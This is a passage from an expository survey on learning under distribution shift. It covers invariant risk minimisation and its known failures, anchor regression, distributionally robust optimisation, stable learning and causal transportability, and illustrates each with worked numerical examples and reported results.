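The penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk in that environment. The modeller sets λ, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the coloured digits to a problem small enough to calculate by hand. The label Y, the digit signal D and the colour signal C are each +1 or −1. D differs from Y 25% of the time in both training environments, while C differs from Y 20% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope is E[Φ²] − E[ΦY].

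| Predictor | Slope, environment 1 | Slope, environment 2 | Sum of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: 0.5D | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Colour: 0.7C | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.51 |

The colour predictor is overconfident in the first environment, where 0.6C would be best, and underconfident in the second, where 0.8C would be. ERM selects it over the digit predictor because its risk is lower. IRMv1 selects the digit predictor once λ exceeds about 24.

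### Colored MNIST

The full version of this problem, Colored MNIST, is the best-known test of IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. A predictor that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time, apart from chance or memorised labels. They then coloured each image to match its final label, except for 20% of the images in the first training environment and 10% in the second. In the test environment, the colour did not match the label for 90% of the images.

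| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

Predicting from colour alone would give 85% accuracy in the training environments, so ERM's 87.4% suggests that the network also memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM's training accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was nearly 50 points higher. That was within about 6 points of a network trained without colour information, although no one had specified colour as the feature for IRM to ignore.

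However, the comparison favoured IRM. According to Kamath and colleagues, the IRM settings came from a random search that picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. A modeller facing a new environment could not use test data in this way. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with many random settings and squared error. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM overall, but the network that did best on IRMv1's training objective had a notably higher test loss than always predicting zero. They knew of no principled way to choose λ.

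Colored MNIST is also easy in one respect, because the digits and labels occur in the same proportions in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that methods that match each label's feature distribution across environments could in principle solve it as well as IRM, but would fail if the mix of digits changed.

### How many environments IRM needs

The original paper includes a guarantee for linear problems. The target is a linear function of some stable hidden variables plus independent noise. The inputs are a linear mixture of these variables and others whose relationship with the target can change freely. Suppose there are d inputs and the representation keeps r independent directions. If roughly d − r + d/r training environments differ enough from one another, a representation that satisfies IRM's condition in all of them also satisfies it in every other environment of this kind.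 The guarantee doesn't require normally distributed data or a causal graph over the inputs.

With 392 inputs and 10 directions, the requirement comes to about 421 environments. IRM needed far fewer in the paper's own simulations. With ten causes, ten effects and only three environments, it estimated the weights on the causes more accurately than ERM or ICP in all eight set-ups, including those where the inputs were scrambled or a hidden variable affected both causes and target. The researchers hoped that a few environments would often be enough in practice, but they could not prove a guarantee for nonlinear representations.

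Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM succeeds in a linear model of classification. Each case has a label of +1 or −1, some features whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment, and d_e features whose relationship with the label varies between environments. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data. Under mild conditions, IRM's solution is the best invariant predictor if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, the solution uses the features whose relationship with the label varies.

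An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose an X-ray has two unstable features, the appearance of its left-right marker (M) and its brightness (B). Each has noise with variance 1. Half the patients at each hospital are ill.

| Hospital | Average M for ill / healthy patients | Average B for ill / healthy patients | Average M + B for ill / healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training hospital | 2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 2 / −2 |
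| Second training hospital | 0 / 0 | 2 / −2 | 2 / −2 |
| New hospital | −2 / 2 | 0 / 0 | −2 / 2 |

Neither feature alone has a stable relationship with illness, but their sum has exactly the same relationship with it at both training hospitals, so a classifier that uses M + B meets IRM's condition. It classifies 92% of patients correctly at either training hospital and 8% at the new one. If the new hospital had been in the training data, the sum would not have met the condition. Each training environment adds an equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, but the equations can be easier to satisfy when there are more unstable features, because each one adds an unknown.

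Using the combination also lowers the training risk, so IRM's objective favours it. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor using only unstable features can make fewer errors in training than the best invariant predictor. In the X-ray example, this happens whenever the stable features alone give the right answer less than 92% of the time.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is lower than the number of environments in the original guarantee, and it doesn't increase with the number of pixels. But it is necessary as well as sufficient, and they expect complex data to have far more unstable features than environments. Photographs, for example, can differ in lighting, background, camera, angle and many other ways.

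### Nonlinear solutions that only look invariant

In the linear model, adding enough environments solves the problem. For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor for which this strategy fails. When an input's unstable features are close to values typical of some training environment, the predictor uses only the stable features. Otherwise, it uses all the features, as ERM would.

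An animal classifier built this way would rely on the background only in photographs unlike those from the training countries. In training it would look almost perfectly invariant. The share of training cases in which it uses unstable features shrinks exponentially as the number of these features grows. With 1,000 of them, the construction can keep this share below one in 30 trillion, and IRMv1's penalty is then tiny. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, the predictor makes the same prediction as ERM in nearly every case. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

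The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the objective barely penalises it. It does not show that gradient descent would find it, and nothing obvious would lead a network to learn such an elaborate rule. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction also relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorise them. The result still rules out any general guarantee based on the value of the objective alone. Such a guarantee would require training environments that nearly cover the possible ones, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM should then do just as well.

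### What the gradient penalty misses

The failures so far arise from too few environments or from representations that are too flexible. Kamath and colleagues found another failure in their two-signal problem. Given any two different environments, the full IRM objective finds the predictor that uses only the digit. IRMv1 finds the same predictor in the version of the problem described earlier, but not when the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time and the colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

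The table gives each predictor's loss, again as half the squared error. IRMv1's penalty is strong enough here to force both slopes to zero. In the test environment, the colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
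| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 depends on colour even more than ERM does. The reason is that its penalty checks only one number per environment, whereas the full condition checks the average label for every possible output. Consider images whose digit suggests the label +1. IRMv1's predictor gives 0.96 if the colour agrees with the digit and 0.29 if it does not. The correct outputs are the average labels in each environment:

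| | Colour agrees with digit | Colour disagrees with digit |
|---|---|---|
| Output of IRMv1's predictor | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Average label, first training environment | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Average label, second training environment | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Average label, test environment | 0 | 0.98 |

The outputs are too high when the signals agree and too low when they disagree. These errors cancel in the slope, so multiplying every output by the same number would not help in any of the three environments, and the penalty is zero. IRMv1 would still choose the same predictor after training on any number of further environments in which the colour disagreed with the label less than 28% of the time.

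In this example, every predictor except the one that is always zero classifies the images identically, because the digit is the stronger signal in training. IRMv1's predicted probabilities express misplaced confidence, which matters if a doctor or another program uses them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-signal problem.

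Sampling also causes trouble, because in a finite dataset even a truly stable feature's correlation with the label varies slightly between environments. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRMv1's exact condition allowed the digit predictor. After they changed the disagreement rates by at most half a percentage point, only the predictor that always gives zero still met the condition. A moderate λ avoids this, but a larger one can make the result collapse abruptly, so the modeller has to choose a λ that is neither too weak nor too strong without data from the new environment.

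Even the full objective can select a worse predictor when several are invariant. In another of their examples, two features each have a stable relationship with the label, but one is informative more often in training than it will be later. IRM selects the predictor that uses that feature because its training loss is lower. Its worst-case loss is slightly higher, at about 0.50 instead of 0.47, but no test of invariance in the training environments would rule it out.

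### Whether IRM recovers causes

Fokoué (2026) still presents IRM as a way to find causal features. He states that any solution to the IRM objective recovers them if the training environments are diverse enough, and he proposes IRMv1 as the remedy for failures under distribution shift. He does not discuss Rosenfeld's or Kamath's results.

A version of the claim is correct for linear data, if diversity means having more environments than unstable feature dimensions. But the proposition is not restricted to linear data, and its proof relies on the work of Arjovsky and colleagues, who had no theorem for the nonlinear case. The claim is also about the full objective, whereas the proposed remedy is IRMv1, which can rely on colour no matter how many environments there are within a certain range.

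It can also be wrong to call the features IRM keeps "causal". In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the stable features can be effects of the label, and IRM keeps them for the same reason it would keep causes. Fokoué gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from several hospitals, in which IRM supposedly identifies anatomical features as causal and image resolution as spurious. The shadow on the lung may well be the right feature to use, but it is an effect of pneumonia. If the detector worked at a new hospital, that would be evidence that the feature is stable, but it wouldn't show whether the feature is a cause.

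The paper's four computer demonstrations do not test the claim, because none of them trains a model with IRM. The closest to a test is an imitation of Colored MNIST, which compares ERM with a predictor that is given the shape directly. It confirms that using shape is safer than using colour when the relationship between colour and label reverses, but it does not test whether IRM can separate shape from colour, as it is meant to do.

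### Successors to IRM

Several later methods keep the idea of invariance but change how they test for it. Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises the variance of the risks across training environments. This would help in the two-signal problem, where IRMv1 fails. The predictor that uses colour has training losses of 0.15 and 0.17, while the digit predictor has 0.18 in both environments, so a strong enough penalty favours the digit predictor.

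Risk extrapolation gives up some of IRM's flexibility in return. If the target is noisier at one hospital than at another, even the best invariant predictor has unequal risks, so it is penalised. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that methods of this type look for a stronger form of invariance, in which the whole distribution of the label given the features stays the same. They also showed that their failure results apply to these methods. In the X-ray example, the sum of marker and brightness has the same distribution among ill patients at both training hospitals, and likewise among healthy ones. The risks are therefore equal, so risk extrapolation would accept the sum too.

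*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) addresses the weakness of IRMv1 more directly. With squared error, IRMv1 requires E[ΦY] to equal E[Φ²] in each environment. Both quantities can change between environments, so they can remain equal while the relationship between prediction and label changes. The paper's alternative, MRI-v1, requires E[ΦY] to be the same in all environments. In the two-signal problem, the predictor that IRMv1 chooses fails this test because its E[ΦY] is 0.70 in one training environment and 0.67 in the other. The digit predictor passes, with 0.64 in both.

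Huh and Baidya report that MRI-v1 came close to the best possible result on several image problems. They prove that it removes all unstable features in linear problems, but only when there are more environments than unstable features, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold still applies. The method also assumes that the labels have the same distribution in every environment, which the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and the NIH would badly violate.

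Information-bottleneck IRM adds a limit on how much information the representation may carry. This can help when the stable features determine the label perfectly. Suppose an animal's shape always reveals whether it is a cow. A representation that includes both shape and background then meets IRM's condition, because the background adds nothing once the shape is known, so IRM need not remove it. A classifier trained on both might still give the background some weight and misclassify a cow on a beach. Limiting the information favours a representation of shape alone. The limit is less useful if the background also identifies every animal in training, since a representation of the background alone would then be just as compact.

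None of these changes removes the need for many varied environments. A more recent approach gets information about unstable features from another source: pairs of inputs that differ only in ways that should not affect the prediction, such as the same bird in front of two backgrounds. Surner and colleagues' Invariance Pair Guidance uses such pairs to correct a network's updates during training. Bai, Currie and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *GRIT*, use them before training the final predictor:

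1. Pass both members of each pair through a network that has already learned general image features, and subtract one set of features from the other.
2. Find the r directions in which these differences vary most.
3. Remove those directions from the features of every training image.
4. Fit a predictor to what remains, using ERM or another method.

In the X-ray example, pairs that vary the marker and pairs that vary the brightness would together reveal both unstable directions. Removing both directions also rules out the sum, even with data from only two hospitals. Pairs that vary only the marker would leave the brightness in place.

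The pairs do not have to be perfect. Two photographs of the same bird may also differ in its pose, and a simple penalty on differences between the two predictions would discourage the use of every feature that varied. GRIT removes only the main directions of variation. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on its error in a new environment, assuming that some linear projection of the features has the same relationship with the label everywhere. With enough pairs, the part of the bound that comes from misjudging the unstable directions falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so four times as many pairs halve it. This part is larger when the pairs are noisy or when one of the unstable features hardly varies within them. Removing too many directions may also discard stable information about the label.

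In experiments on versions of Colored MNIST and of a bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, adding GRIT to each of eight training methods raised average accuracy under shift. On a dataset of cars with two misleading cues, using pairs for both cues worked better than using pairs for either one alone. The researchers knew the cues in advance in all these experiments.

IRM uses only environment labels to identify what a predictor should ignore, and it may need more environments than are available. GRIT can work with fewer, but someone has to supply pairs that cover the relevant variation. This is easy for bird photographs, because a photographer can vary the background. It would have been harder for the COVID-19 X-rays, because researchers did not know that models were using the left-right markers until they audited the trained models.

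## Prediction under limited shifts

Invariant causal prediction and IRM are designed to discard every feature whose relationship with the target changes between environments. This makes sense if the changes can be arbitrarily large, as assumed in the minimax result. If they are moderate, discarding such features can lose more accuracy than it saves, as the smoking example showed. A modeller who expects moderate changes can choose a limited set of shifts and minimise the worst-case risk over that set.

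### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the modeller has recorded a variable, called the anchor, that drives the differences between environments. The anchor can be a number or a label, such as the hospital or the day, but no other variable in the model may affect it. The modeller needs it only for training.

Let r = Y − bX be the error of a linear predictor, with all variables centred on zero. Let r_A be the part of this error that a linear regression on the anchor would predict. If the anchor is a hospital label, r_A is simply the average error at each hospital. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

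E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²]

The first term is the squared error that the anchor does not explain, and the second is γ times the squared error that it does. The two parts of the error are uncorrelated, so with γ = 1 the terms add up to the ordinary squared error, and the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ increases the penalty on predictions that are too high on average in some environments and too low in others.

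Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a small example that fits the earlier story of smoking (S), deprivation (D) and cancer (Y). Let the anchor A be 1 in a city with cheap tobacco and −1 in an equally large city with expensive tobacco. Nobody has recorded deprivation, and every noise term has variance 1:

D ← noise

S ← A + D + noise

Y ← S + 2D + noise

Write M for the noise in smoking and N for the noise in cancer. The predictor bS then has the error

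Y − bS = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)D + (1 − b)M + N

Only the first term depends on the anchor, so the loss is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²

and the best coefficient is b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ). With γ = 1 this gives the least-squares value of 1.67, which is again too high as an estimate of the effect of smoking because nobody recorded deprivation. As γ grows, b approaches the true effect, 1.

That limit is the estimate from instrumental-variable regression, a standard causal method that uses only the variation in an input caused by an outside variable. Average smoking and average cancer are both 2 units higher in the city with cheap tobacco, so the method estimates an effect of 2/2 = 1. At the other extreme, setting γ = 0 ignores the differences between the cities and gives a coefficient of 2.

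Suppose tobacco prices in a new city shift smoking by t, so that S ← t + D + noise. The table gives the expected squared error of four predictors, all fitted to the original two cities.

| Predictor | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2.24 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
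| γ → ∞ (causal effect) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal predictor has the same error everywhere, but it beats the predictor with γ = 5 only when the shift exceeds about 3.5, well outside the range of the training cities.

In this example, the error in the new city under a shift of t is the loss above with t² in place of γ, so the loss exactly equals the highest error over shifts between −√γ and √γ. Minimising the loss with γ = 5 therefore gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24, in either direction. Least squares does the same for shifts of up to 1, the size of those in training.

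Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved the general version for linear models, including models with hidden variables. The predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor produced in training and up to √γ times as large. If the anchor never moved an input, directly or through other variables, even a very large γ gives no protection against a shift in that input. The guarantee also covers only shifts that add an amount to a variable. It doesn't cover wider screening that halves the effect of cancer on weight loss, because that changes a coefficient.

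### Anchors that affect the target

Instrumental-variable regression requires that the anchor affect the target only through the inputs. Anchor regression drops this requirement. Suppose tobacco costs the same in both cities, but one is more deprived:

D ← A + noise

S ← D + noise

The equation for cancer stays the same. The best coefficient is now 3 − 2/(2 + γ), so raising γ moves it away from the true effect of smoking. This is right for prediction, because heavier smoking in a new city is now a sign of deprivation, which also causes cancer.

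If t now stands for a shift in deprivation, the predictors for the four values of γ have the same errors as in the table, but their coefficients are 2, 2.33, 2.71 and 3. The causal coefficient, 1, has an error of 5 + 4t², which is higher than the least squares error for every size of shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise found that when the shift acted on a hidden variable, the causal effect predicted worse than least squares at every size of shift.

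This flexibility means the modeller can no longer assume that the coefficients are causal effects, even when γ is large. A partial check is to compare the coefficients at γ = 0 and as γ → ∞. If they are the same, every value of γ in between also gives those coefficients, and under some further conditions they are causal effects. In both versions of the smoking example they differ, which is a warning that something other than smoking links the anchor or smoking to cancer.

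### Bike rentals and intensive care

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The inputs were temperature, how warm it felt, humidity and wind speed, and the anchor was the day. They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four. They measured performance on bad days by the 90% quantile of the daily error, the level that the error stays below on nine days in ten. With γ at about 2, this quantile was 10% lower than with least squares.

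The gain is probably a little overstated, because they chose γ by its performance on the test blocks. For practical use, they recommend holding out whole environments from the training data and choosing the γ that minimizes the high quantile on them. This works only if future environments differ in roughly the way past ones did.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger evaluation in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients, to predict circulatory failure, kidney failure and the results of two blood tests. As an example of an unstable correlation, they cite drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors give these drugs to severely ill patients, so the drugs are correlated with higher mortality, and the strength of the correlation depends on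 each hospital's treatment policy.

The study also introduced anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to an ensemble of decision trees. The linear theorem does not cover it. The researchers kept three databases mainly for testing because they expected these to differ most from the rest. One covered children in China, another covered patients with suspected infections, and the third had sparser records. The anchor penalty improved performance in new databases, especially in the least similar ones. The theory predicts this pattern, though the shifts between these hospitals surely included more than additive ones. The penalty still seemed to work when other variables might have affected the anchor.

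Londschien and colleagues also asked how long an outside model remains useful as a hospital collects its own data. With very few local patients, the hospital should use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model to local data, and with enough, it can train a new model on local data alone.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Anchor regression is one case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over a set 𝒬 of distributions:

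minimise over f: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A common choice of 𝒬 is a "ball" of all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. If the distance is an f-divergence, the ball typically contains reweighted versions of the training data, in which some kinds of patient become more common but no new kind appears. The Wasserstein distance measures how far cases must move to turn one distribution into the other, so its ball can include distributions with patients whose measurements differ slightly from any in the data.

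Some familiar methods solve problems of this type. Suppose a new clinic's instruments add independent errors to each input, with variance at most γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the worst-case squared error is the training error plus γ Σ_j b_j². The second term is the penalty in ridge regression, a standard way to keep coefficients small.

The radius of the ball is hard to choose. According to Kim and colleagues, a small ball protects against small perturbations but can exclude a target environment that has the same groups as the training data in very different proportions. A ball large enough to include that environment also includes many implausible ones, which can make the predictor too cautious.

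### Protection over mixtures of groups

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a narrower set. In group DRO, the modeller divides the training data into groups, and 𝒬 contains every mixture of them. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it can never exceed the highest of them. The problem therefore reduces to

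minimise over f: max over groups g of R^g(f)

The shifts that group DRO covers depend on how the groups are chosen. In the earlier example, 80% of cows stood on grass in one country and 90% in the other, with matching figures for camels on sand. If each country is a group, every mixture has between 80% and 90% of its cows on grass, so a third country with 20% lies outside the set. If the groups are instead cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, the third country is a mixture of them. A rule that uses the background is then wrong for every animal in two of the groups, so group DRO would favour a rule that uses the animal's shape. But the modeller has to know that the background is the problem and label it in every training photograph.

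Sagawa and colleagues used this second kind of grouping. Their Waterbirds dataset puts photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also used MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. In that dataset, words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives test accuracy.

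| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Sampling all groups equally | 95.1% | 88.0% | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Sampling all groups equally was nearly as good as group DRO on Waterbirds but failed on MultiNLI. Group DRO alone was also not enough, because a large network can fit every training example. This brings the training loss close to zero in all groups, so minimising the largest group loss no longer favours one group over another. On a third dataset, of celebrity faces, ERM and group DRO both reached only 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%.

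These tests used new images and sentences from the same groups as in training. If a new environment is not a mixture of those groups, minimising the training risks does not limit the risk there. In the first smoking example, any given coefficient has the same error in the city with cheap tobacco as in the city with expensive tobacco. Group DRO therefore chooses the least-squares coefficient, 1.67, which has an error of 3.67 in both cities and in every mixture of them. In a new city with t = 3, its error is 7.22, while anchor regression with γ = 9 would have an error of 4.64.

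Anchor regression's protection extends beyond the training cities because it assumes that smoking has the same linear effect on cancer at unobserved levels. Group DRO makes no such assumption, so its protection over mixtures holds even where the linear model is badly wrong. Kim and colleagues extend the mixture idea by allowing mixtures of the relationships P(Y|X) from several training sources, with weights that stay within a chosen distance of reference weights. They combine these mixtures with a small Wasserstein ball around unlabelled inputs from the new environment, and report the largest gains when such inputs are very scarce.

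### Rare shifts and noisy environments

Group DRO has another weakness when the groups are environments such as hospitals. An environment's risk is the square of its average error plus the variance of the errors around that average. If one hospital's outcomes are harder to predict, it can have the highest risk under every reasonable predictor, and group DRO will concentrate on it without making the predictor more robust to shifts. Anchor regression avoids this because γ multiplies only the squares of the average errors.

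Anchor regression averages squared shifts over all environments, so rare shifts count for little. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the data, the first input shifts by 1 in either direction. In the other 10%, the second input shifts by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so protecting against the rare shift takes γ = 10. This also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, three times as large as any that input has in the data, and raises the error in the common environments.

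Londschien's remedy replaces the average of the squared errors with their conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of the environments. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the protected set includes the rare shift. If the noise level is the same in every environment, a very small α and γ = 1 give the same predictor as group DRO, and a larger γ extends the protection beyond the training shifts. But when the shifts are normally distributed, using CVaR is equivalent to raising γ in ordinary anchor regression and gives less precise estimates.

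In the newest test of these methods, Londschien trained models to predict the logarithm of the total charge for a New York taxi trip, using about six million trips from July 2019, and tested them on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The anchor was the pickup zone, which took 261 values. For linear models, decision trees and neural networks, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones and left the overall average error about the same. Londschien matched the models by their average error in April 2020, which a modeller in 2019 could not have done, so the test shows that better settings existed but not how to find them in advance.

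### Stable learning

Stable learning works with a single pooled dataset, without the recorded anchor that anchor regression needs or the group labels that group DRO needs. An early example is Kuang and colleagues' *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (2018). Peng Cui and Susan Athey have presented the approach as common ground between causal inference and machine learning. Stable learning borrows from covariate balancing, in which a researcher weights patients so that the treated and untreated groups resemble each other in everything except the treatment. It extends this to every input, choosing weights that make the inputs uncorrelated, or fully independent, and then fits an ordinary model to the weighted data.

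The method can help when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relationship. Suppose patients have an illness of severity S, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and spend S² days in intensive care. A hospital uses a portable X-ray machine (V = 1) for 20% of patients with severity 0 or 1 and for 80% of those with severity 2. The machine has no effect on the length of stay, but least squares gives V a coefficient of 0.37 in a linear model of S and V. This happens because a linear function of S cannot fit S², and V partly corrects the error because the machine is used more often for the patients who stay longest.

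The modeller weights each patient by P(V)/P(V|S) to make severity and machine independent. For instance, severe patients without the portable machine get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and those with it get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In the weighted data, V no longer improves the prediction, and its coefficient is zero. The table shows the squared error at the first hospital and at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

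| Model | First hospital | Portable machines for all |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.198 | 0.280 |
| Weighted least squares | 0.222 | 0.222 |

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) cites a result by Xu and colleagues that a linear model gives unstable inputs coefficients of zero if it has unlimited data and the inputs are fully independent once the samples are reweighted. This holds even if the true relationship is nonlinear. The result concerns covariate shift, where the unstable inputs don't help predict the outcome once the stable ones are known.

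The weights are unnecessary if the model can represent the true relationship. Adding S² as an input would bring the coefficient on V to zero without weighting. Weighting also cannot stop the model from using a variable that the target causes. In the original smoking example, the average cancer score given smoking (S) and weight loss (W) is ½S + ½W. Weights that depend only on S and W leave this average unchanged, so weighted least squares would still use weight loss.

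*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (2020) introduced decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), a version that learns the weights and the regression together. In the paper's experiments, DWR estimated coefficients more accurately than the alternatives and predicted more stably across unknown test environments. According to the paper, though, DWR may do worse than standard methods when the test data resemble the training data, as happened at the first hospital above.

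Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few patients with large weights can largely determine the fit. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the X-ray example, the 300 patients have an effective sample size of 200. If the hospital used the portable machine for 95% of severe patients and 5% of the others, it would be about 63.

Real datasets have many more inputs. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* points out that DWR and the related method SRDO need an enormous sample because they remove the correlations among all inputs, including strong but harmless ones between stable inputs. More patients would not help if the hospital used the machine for every severe case and for nobody else. Three of the six combinations of severity and machine would then never occur, so no weights could make the two independent.

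## Using a causal graph to decide what transfers

Most of the methods described so far search the data for stable relationships or assume a limit on how much environments differ. A researcher who understands how the data arise can instead draw the causal graph, mark the mechanisms that may differ in the new environment, and derive what will still hold there.

### Carrying an effect from one city to another

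In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed this approach for experimental results. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial of a treatment X in Los Angeles and want to know its effect on an outcome Y in New York, where they can observe people but not run a trial. The effect is transportable if the researchers can calculate it from the trial, the observational data from both cities and the assumptions in the graph.

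A selection diagram records those assumptions. It is the causal graph that the two cities share, with an extra node S pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. The missing arrows are the strong assumptions. If no S points at the outcome Y, the researcher assumes that Y depends on its causes in the same way in both cities. A researcher who knew nothing about the cities would have to point an S at every variable, and could then learn nothing about New York from the trial.

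Suppose the cities differ only in their residents' ages, so the only S points at age (Z). The effect within each age group is then the same in both cities, and only the sizes of the groups change:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The star marks quantities for New York. If the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 among the young and 0.3 among the old, its average effect in a population that is half young and half old is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. If 80% of New Yorkers are old, the average effect there is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26. Demographers have reweighted groups like this for over a century, and the diagram adds a way to tell when the reweighting is correct.

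It can go wrong with a variable that seems as suitable as age. Pearl and Bareinboim consider data that record language skills but not age. Skills are related to age but affect neither the treatment nor the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of Los Angeles is old, and that 90% of the old and 10% of the young there have good language skills. The effect is then 0.28 among people with good skills and 0.12 among the rest. In New York, 74% of people have good skills, so reweighting by skill gives an effect of about 0.24. The true effect depends on why New Yorkers have better skills:

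- If 80% of them are old, and skills depend on age as in Los Angeles, the effect is 0.26.
- If half of them are old, but 58% of the young have good skills, the effect is 0.20.

Reweighting by skill is wrong in both cases, and researchers cannot tell from the 74% figure which case they face. In the first case, S points to age, so they need to find out how old New Yorkers are. In the second, S points to language skills, which do not affect the outcome, so the Los Angeles result applies unchanged.

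A variable that the treatment itself affects needs another formula. Suppose a drug works partly by lowering a marker in the blood, and S points at the marker because New Yorkers respond to the drug differently. The right weights are then the marker levels among New Yorkers who take the drug:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

Suppose that 10% of treated trial patients with a low marker level fall ill, as do 30% of those with a high level. If these rates also hold in a city where the drug brings 80% of patients to a low level, the risk for treated patients there is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If the drug brings only half of patients to a low level, the risk is 20%. Ordinary records from New York can be used to estimate this share for the city, provided that no hidden variable affects both who takes the drug and the marker.

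### A graph with no formula

Some diagrams allow no formula at all. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give the smallest one. X affects Y, a hidden variable U affects both, and S points at Y. To prove that no formula exists, they construct two models that fit the diagram. In both, U is a fair coin and X ← U, while S is 0 in Los Angeles and 1 in New York. The models differ in how they produce Y:

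Model 1: Y is 1 if an odd number of X, U and S are 1.

Model 2: Y is 1 if S is 1 or if X and U differ.

| | Share with Y = 1, model 1 | Share with Y = 1, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, ordinary records | 0 | 0 |
| Los Angeles, trial, for either value of X | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| New York, ordinary records | 1 | 1 |
| New York, if everyone had X = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first three rows cover everything researchers could learn without an experiment in New York. They are the same for both models, so researchers could not tell the models apart by collecting the same data on more patients. They could estimate the effect directly from the New York records if there were no hidden variable U, or apply the Los Angeles result unchanged if there were no S.

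Bareinboim and Pearl also provide an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists and otherwise identifies the part of the graph that prevents it. If there is no formula, the graph and the data are not enough on their own, but a further assumption, such as that effects add up, may still make the calculation possible.

### Removing an unstable mechanism from a prediction

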